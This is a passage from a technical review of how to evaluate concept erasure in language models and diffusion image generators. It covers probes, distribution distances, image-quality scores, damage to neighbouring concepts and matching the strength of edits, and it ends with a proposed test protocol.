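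Testing an edit with one nonlinear probe isn't enough. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that an edit could stop a specific nonlinear probe from predicting a concept, but that the protection didn't carry over to other kinds. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks could predict the concept no better than chance after one edit, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. Such a machine classifies each activation mainly by the training examples closest to it, so it can find a concept that the edit has scattered into many small pockets, which a neural network may fail to learn. The study now reports the best result from ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines).

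Simai and colleagues made a similar check on their autoencoder. Three kinds of probe for gender in biographies all scored within about 3 percentage points of always guessing the more common answer. On a dataset of tweets, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, a neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. Testing with the neural network alone would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

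Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adds minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the concept labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take more bits if a probe needs thousands of examples to learn the concept than if it needs ten, even when the final accuracy is the same.

Chance-level probe accuracy is the right standard for an edit meant to make two clouds identical, but not for one meant only to undo what the network learned. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) studied networks that had to forget part of their training data. Even on a network retrained from scratch without that data, the usual standard for successful forgetting, a linear probe scored 83.3% and a nonlinear probe 86.7%. A network that has never seen a lynx may still tell lynxes from cats by features it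 learned from other animals.

Testing only a model's outputs can miss knowledge that remains in its activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied seven forgetting methods to a small image classifier. Several reduced its accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, yet a linear probe could still recover the class from its activations. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) instead retrains edited language models to see whether the knowledge returns. In tests on 18 concepts, models edited with existing methods could relearn the knowledge. Editing the token embeddings as well reduced the accuracy they regained by up to a third.

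A simpler test of outputs is to ask for the concept without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities and artistic styles. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions that avoid its name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for "dog". In a sample of these descriptions, four native English speakers chose the right concept from five options for 91% of the short ones and 93% of the long ones. The table shows how often a classifier found the target object in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

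| Edit | Name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but reduced them by only about 60% when the prompt described them at length. UCE did worse on names but slightly better on descriptions, so a test with names alone would have ranked MACE above UCE, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about descriptions.

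The row for the unedited model is essential for interpreting erasure scores. For celebrities, MACE scores 97.6% for erasure on long descriptions, but the unedited model already scores 92.5% because Stable Diffusion can rarely draw the right person from a description.

These percentages also depend on the classifier, which judges images unlike those it was trained on. Wei and colleagues compared three classifiers with hand labels. The one they chose classified 97% of unedited images correctly but only 65% to 70% of edited ones. The accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with text, fell from 96.5% to about 50%. High accuracy on unedited images is poor evidence that a classifier can judge edited ones.

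The most common automatic score also uses CLIP. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the prompt's, usually multiplied by 100. *Empty SPACE* (2026), like many papers, counts a lower score on the target concept as better erasure. But a picture of grey noise matches the word "cat" even less than a good picture of a dog does, so an edit that ruins the image counts as better erasure than one that produces a good dog. *Empty SPACE* partly guards against this by also measuring how far the target's images have moved from the originals and treating a large change as destructive. If the edit is supposed to turn cats into dogs, a more direct test is to check that the images show dogs.

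### Does the moved distribution match the reference?

Probes test whether the edited target activations differ from the reference activations, and a distance measures the size of the difference. The obvious choice for a transport edit is the 2-Wasserstein distance. Both sets of activations should come from held-out examples, since a flexible map can match the examples it was fitted on and still fail to match new ones.

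In thousands of dimensions, however, this distance mostly reflects random sampling. Suppose we draw two sets of 1,000 activations from the same Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. The true distance is zero, but the measured distance is between 87 and 91. If we move one set by a distance of 10, the measured distance rises by less than 1. A Wasserstein distance between samples therefore means little without a baseline, such as the distance between two equal halves of the reference data.

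Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is easier to estimate. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two points are, and compares similarity within each distribution with similarity across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $q$. The kernel determines which differences between $p$ and $q$ the MMD measures. With the inner product $x^\top y$, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the means, so shifting by the difference in means always gives zero on the data used to fit the shift. A Gaussian kernel gives zero only if the distributions are identical. Its width still matters, because a very wide kernel measures little beyond the difference in means, and a very narrow one treats all points as equally different from each other.

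FID and KID, the two standard measures of image quality, are versions of these distances. Both compare features that an image-recognition network computes for two sets of images. FID puts the features' means and covariances into the formula for the squared distance between Gaussians. KID is a squared MMD, usually with a cubic kernel, in which case it depends only on averages of products of up to three features.

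FID and KID can therefore both be zero for two different distributions. For example, the standard Gaussian and the reference split equally between $-1$ and $1$ have the same mean, variance and third moment. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 does detect the difference, with a squared MMD of about 0.044.

A distance between clouds of activations doesn't show where each activation went, so the sorted and reverse maps of the cat values would both get a perfect score. To tell the two maps apart, the evaluator needs to test whether each activation kept the information it should have, for example with a probe for how formal the sentence is.

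### Do neighbours survive?

The quickest test is to measure how far the edit moves the activations of lynx sentences, though a concept can survive a large shift or be removed by a small one. A more informative test compares two lynx probes, one trained before the edit and one trained after it. If only the new probe works on the edited activations, the information is still present, but later layers may no longer be able to use it. If both fail, the edit has probably destroyed the information.

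*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) instead compares each vector's nearest neighbours before and after the edit. This needs no labels, but it counts some desirable changes as damage. For example, erasing gender should move "actress" closer to "actor".

The ultimate test of an edit is whether the model can still write about a lynx or draw one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark that tests this in image generators. It groups each target with paraphrases, which should disappear too, and with similar concepts, which should survive. They erased one target at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated images from at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt, and used CLIP to label each image. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each concept after they erased "cat".

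| Edit | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 75% | 94% | 42% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 45% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 74% | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 12% | 27% | 15% | 100% |

Receler removed cats most thoroughly, but it also removed most of the big cats. Each of the other four edits lowered the lynx score by 19 to 25 points, more than it lowered the tiger score. AdvUnlearn preserved tigers and panthers best, but the model still drew kittens. None of the five edits affected houses, so testing only unrelated concepts would have shown no damage.

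Labels also don't show whether an edit has damaged the quality of the pictures. Even when the edited models drew the right animal, it often had misplaced body parts. In the three edits that Amara and colleagues scored for freedom from visual flaws, removing "cat" lowered the automatic score from 87.7 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people compared images from UCE with the originals and also preferred the originals for quality, although UCE had protected similar concepts best on average.

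EraseBench has weaknesses. Only 53% of the unedited model's pictures of a "seal" counted as seals, and this rose to 67–74% after three of the five methods had supposedly erased the concept. The most likely reason is that "seal" competes with labels such as "fur seal". Amara and colleagues also used an empty prompt as the reference wherever a method needed one. Bui and colleagues found that a closely related reference does less harm, so some of these methods could probably do better with one.

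EMMA compares five similar concepts with a random selection from the same domain. The table gives the results for everyday objects, with FID for the generated images (lower is better).

| Edit | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.9 |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.8 |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |

The edits did about three to nine times as much damage to similar objects as to random ones, measured in percentage points lost. For celebrities, MACE did almost the same damage to similar and random ones. The object figures probably understate the harm to very close neighbours, because ChatGPT chose the similar concepts from the same list of 79 everyday objects. That list has no lynx or tiger, and the published example of a concept similar to "cat" is "dog".

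In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used much finer categories, with 34 kinds of flower and 94 breeds of dog. Their method, NLCE, suppresses the target's directions in the text representation and adds back those the target shares with its neighbours. It then finds the parts of the image where traces of the target remain and blanks out the network's features there. The table shows how often a specialised classifier still found the target, and then how often it recognised the other classes.

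| Edit | Alpine sea holly | Camellia | Chesapeake Bay retriever | Bluetick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0%; 65% | 0%; 70% | 0%; 61% | 0%; 73% |
| SLD | 0%; 82% | 16%; 72% | 0%; 57% | 8%; 67% |
| GLoCE | 32%; 79% | 92%; 79% | 84%; 74% | 28%; 74% |
| NLCE | 0%; 82% | 12%; 84% | 16%; 79% | 0%; 76% |

NLCE preserved the other classes best in all four tests, although its lead over SLD on alpine sea holly is less than half a percentage point. Each figure for a target comes from only 25 images, so NLCE's 12% for camellias represents three images. The figures for other classes come from many more images, but they are averages over every other flower or breed, so a hound that closely resembles a Bluetick has the same weight as a lapdog.

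When Shi and colleagues erased ten breeds at once, NLCE kept 92% of the others, more than it kept after erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, the method uses a gate that checks whether the prompt mentions one of them and applies only the matching edits, so most prompts about other breeds go through unedited. Changing how much of the neighbours' directions the method restores left retention at exactly 91.9%, which supports this explanation. The test with ten breeds therefore measures how well the gate recognises names more than how much the edit affects neighbours.

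The same paper shows two opposite errors that a target score can hide. MACE was the best method at removing ten flowers, with only 1% of the targets recognised. But the classifier also recognised none of the flowers MACE was meant to keep, and the CLIP score fell from 32.7 to 20.2, so the edit had destroyed the whole subject of flowers. After NLCE removes alpine sea holly, by contrast, its pictures still look much like that flower, but they count as erased because the classifier now labels them as clematis or oxeye daisy.

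### How an average hides local damage

Current tests often average over many retained concepts. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, uses benchmarks that pair 100 erased concepts with 100 others to keep.

Suppose a model recognises each of 100 retained concepts 95% of the time. An edit does not affect 95 of them but lowers accuracy on the five closest to the target to 45%. The average is still 92.5%, the same as if accuracy on every concept had fallen by 2.5 points.

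The harmonic mean of erasure and retention doesn't solve the problem. If the edit removes the target 98% of the time, the score over all retained concepts is

$$\frac{2}{1/0.98 + 1/0.925} \approx 0.95,$$

but over the five neighbours alone it is

$$\frac{2}{1/0.98 + 1/0.45} \approx 0.62.$$

Across EraseBench's ten groups of objects, Receler has the best harmonic mean of the five methods, 0.78, and similar concepts survive 65% of the time. But if we apply the same formula to the published figures for "cat", Receler scores 0.39, the lowest of the five.

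An evaluation should report results for each concept separately, or at least group concepts by their similarity to the target. Each concept also needs its own baseline, because concepts that the unedited model draws poorly tend to get worse under any edit. Bui and colleagues also record the classifier's average confidence, which can reveal damage before the label changes.

### Who picks the neighbours

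Evaluators have to choose which concepts count as close to the edited one, and their choice can change the result. Amara and colleagues used language models and the ImageNet hierarchy, then had people remove concepts that image generators draw badly. Their published list still includes "violin" as similar to "emerald", presumably because of a copying error.

NLCE automatically chooses which neighbouring concepts to protect from Wikipedia titles. For the Bluetick, a dog breed, it found sensible neighbours such as the beagle and the basset hound, but also the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound. For the chow, another breed, it returned the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's and the businessman Shou Zi Chew, and the edit then failed to remove the breed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead returned real dogs.

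The evaluator also has to separate neighbours used to fit the edit from neighbours that weren't, because an edit that preserves the first group may still damage the second. Shi and colleagues tested on the Stanford Dogs collection, which also contains beagles and basset hounds. Their retention score may therefore mix breeds that NLCE explicitly protected with breeds it didn't, and they don't report the two groups separately.

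Adding neighbours to the list of concepts to preserve can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and gradually added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list, the pictures of those animals improved, but the cat began to reappear. A retention score for listed neighbours should therefore always come with an erasure score from the same run.

### Does general ability survive?

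For language models, the usual measure is perplexity on ordinary text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log p_i\right).$$

A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity detects broad damage well but is nearly insensitive to local damage. For example, if one token in 10,000 depends on knowledge of lynxes, and an edit divides the probability of each of those tokens by about 150, a perplexity of 10 rises only to about 10.005.

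When a second model scores text written by the edited model, perplexity measures how predictable that text is. A damaged model can therefore score well if its text is dull or repetitive. Accuracy on an exam such as MMLU avoids this problem, but such exams have few questions about any particular nearby concept.

The usual check for image generators is FID against real photographs. FID can mislead because it measures how closely a collection of images resembles ordinary photographs, without checking whether each image matches its prompt. In the EMMA tests, ESD and UCE improved FID while making the model worse at drawing the objects they were supposed to keep.

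The CLIP score takes the prompt into account, but it is too coarse to distinguish close neighbours. After AdaVD erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the CLIP score was 35.03, slightly above the unedited model's 34.97. But the classifier recognised only 61% of the images of other breeds, so CLIP evidently scores an image of the wrong breed almost as high as one of the right breed.

A more sensitive method is to generate an image from the same prompt and the same noise before and after the edit, then measure how different the two look. The standard measure is LPIPS, which compares the features that a vision network computes for each image. It detects small changes to things that should have stayed the same, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of background from the disappearance of a lynx named in the prompt.

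### Matching the strength of edits

Almost every method has a setting that trades erasure against preservation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, this setting is the number of dimensions the edit keeps, and the concept gets steadily harder to recover as that number falls. Comparing two methods at their default settings may therefore show only which default erases more strongly.

The differences can be larger than those between methods. Shi and colleagues varied one setting of NLCE while erasing three celebrities, and the share of other celebrities that survived ranged from 86% to 95%. On the same test, NLCE and GLoCE, its closest rival, never differed by more than 2 points. The published comparison also matches the best of the four settings on that test, which gives NLCE a small advantage if its rivals ran at their standard settings. (For ten dogs and ten flowers, they reported the worst of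 three settings, so they didn't always choose the most flattering one.)

Methods can be compared more fairly by running each at several strengths and comparing their effects on nearby concepts at the strengths where they leave the same amount of the target concept. A method's failure to reach that amount at any strength is also a result.

### A protocol

The following test would address most of these problems for an edit that removes "cat". For a language model, answers to questions about each concept can replace the images.

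1. Before fitting anything, choose 100 concepts to keep: 20 close to the cat, 30 further away and 50 unrelated. Find the close ones in several ways, such as human judgement, a classifier's mistakes on unedited outputs, and the distance between average activations. Include correlated concepts such as sofas and vets. Check that the unedited model can handle each concept, and report any weak ones separately.
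2. Allow the editor to use ten of the close concepts for fitting and keep the other ten for testing. Divide the texts and prompts into fitting, tuning and test sets, with all tokens from one text in the same set.
3. Run each method at six or more strengths. On the tuning set, find the strength at which the model still produces a cat in 5% of its answers to prompts that name one, and use that strength from then on.
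4. On the test set, ask for cats by name, by paraphrase and by long description, and put the unedited model's results beside the edited model's. If the edit claims to remove the concept from the activations, train new linear probes, neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Choose the best on the tuning set and compare its test accuracy with always guessing the most common answer.
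5. Calculate the MMD, with a Gaussian kernel, between the edited cat activations and held-out reference activations. Then mix the two sets, split them at random 1,000 times and recalculate it each time, which shows how large a value chance alone produces.
6. Generate at least 140 outputs per retained concept from each model, using many different prompts. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% in a single concept. Report the change for every concept, and give separate averages for close concepts used in fitting, close concepts held out, more distant concepts and unrelated ones.
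7. Report the five worst concepts too, but identify them with half of the outputs and measure them with the other half. Among 100 undamaged concepts with a true rate of 95%, the worst would score only about 90% on 140 outputs by chance.
8. Measure perplexity and exam accuracy for a language model, or FID and agreement with the prompt for an image generator. Treat these as checks for broad damage only.
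9. Show people pairs of outputs without telling them which model produced which, as in the 203-person study of ETC. Ask whether the cat is gone, whether the lynx is still a lynx, and whether either output is broken.
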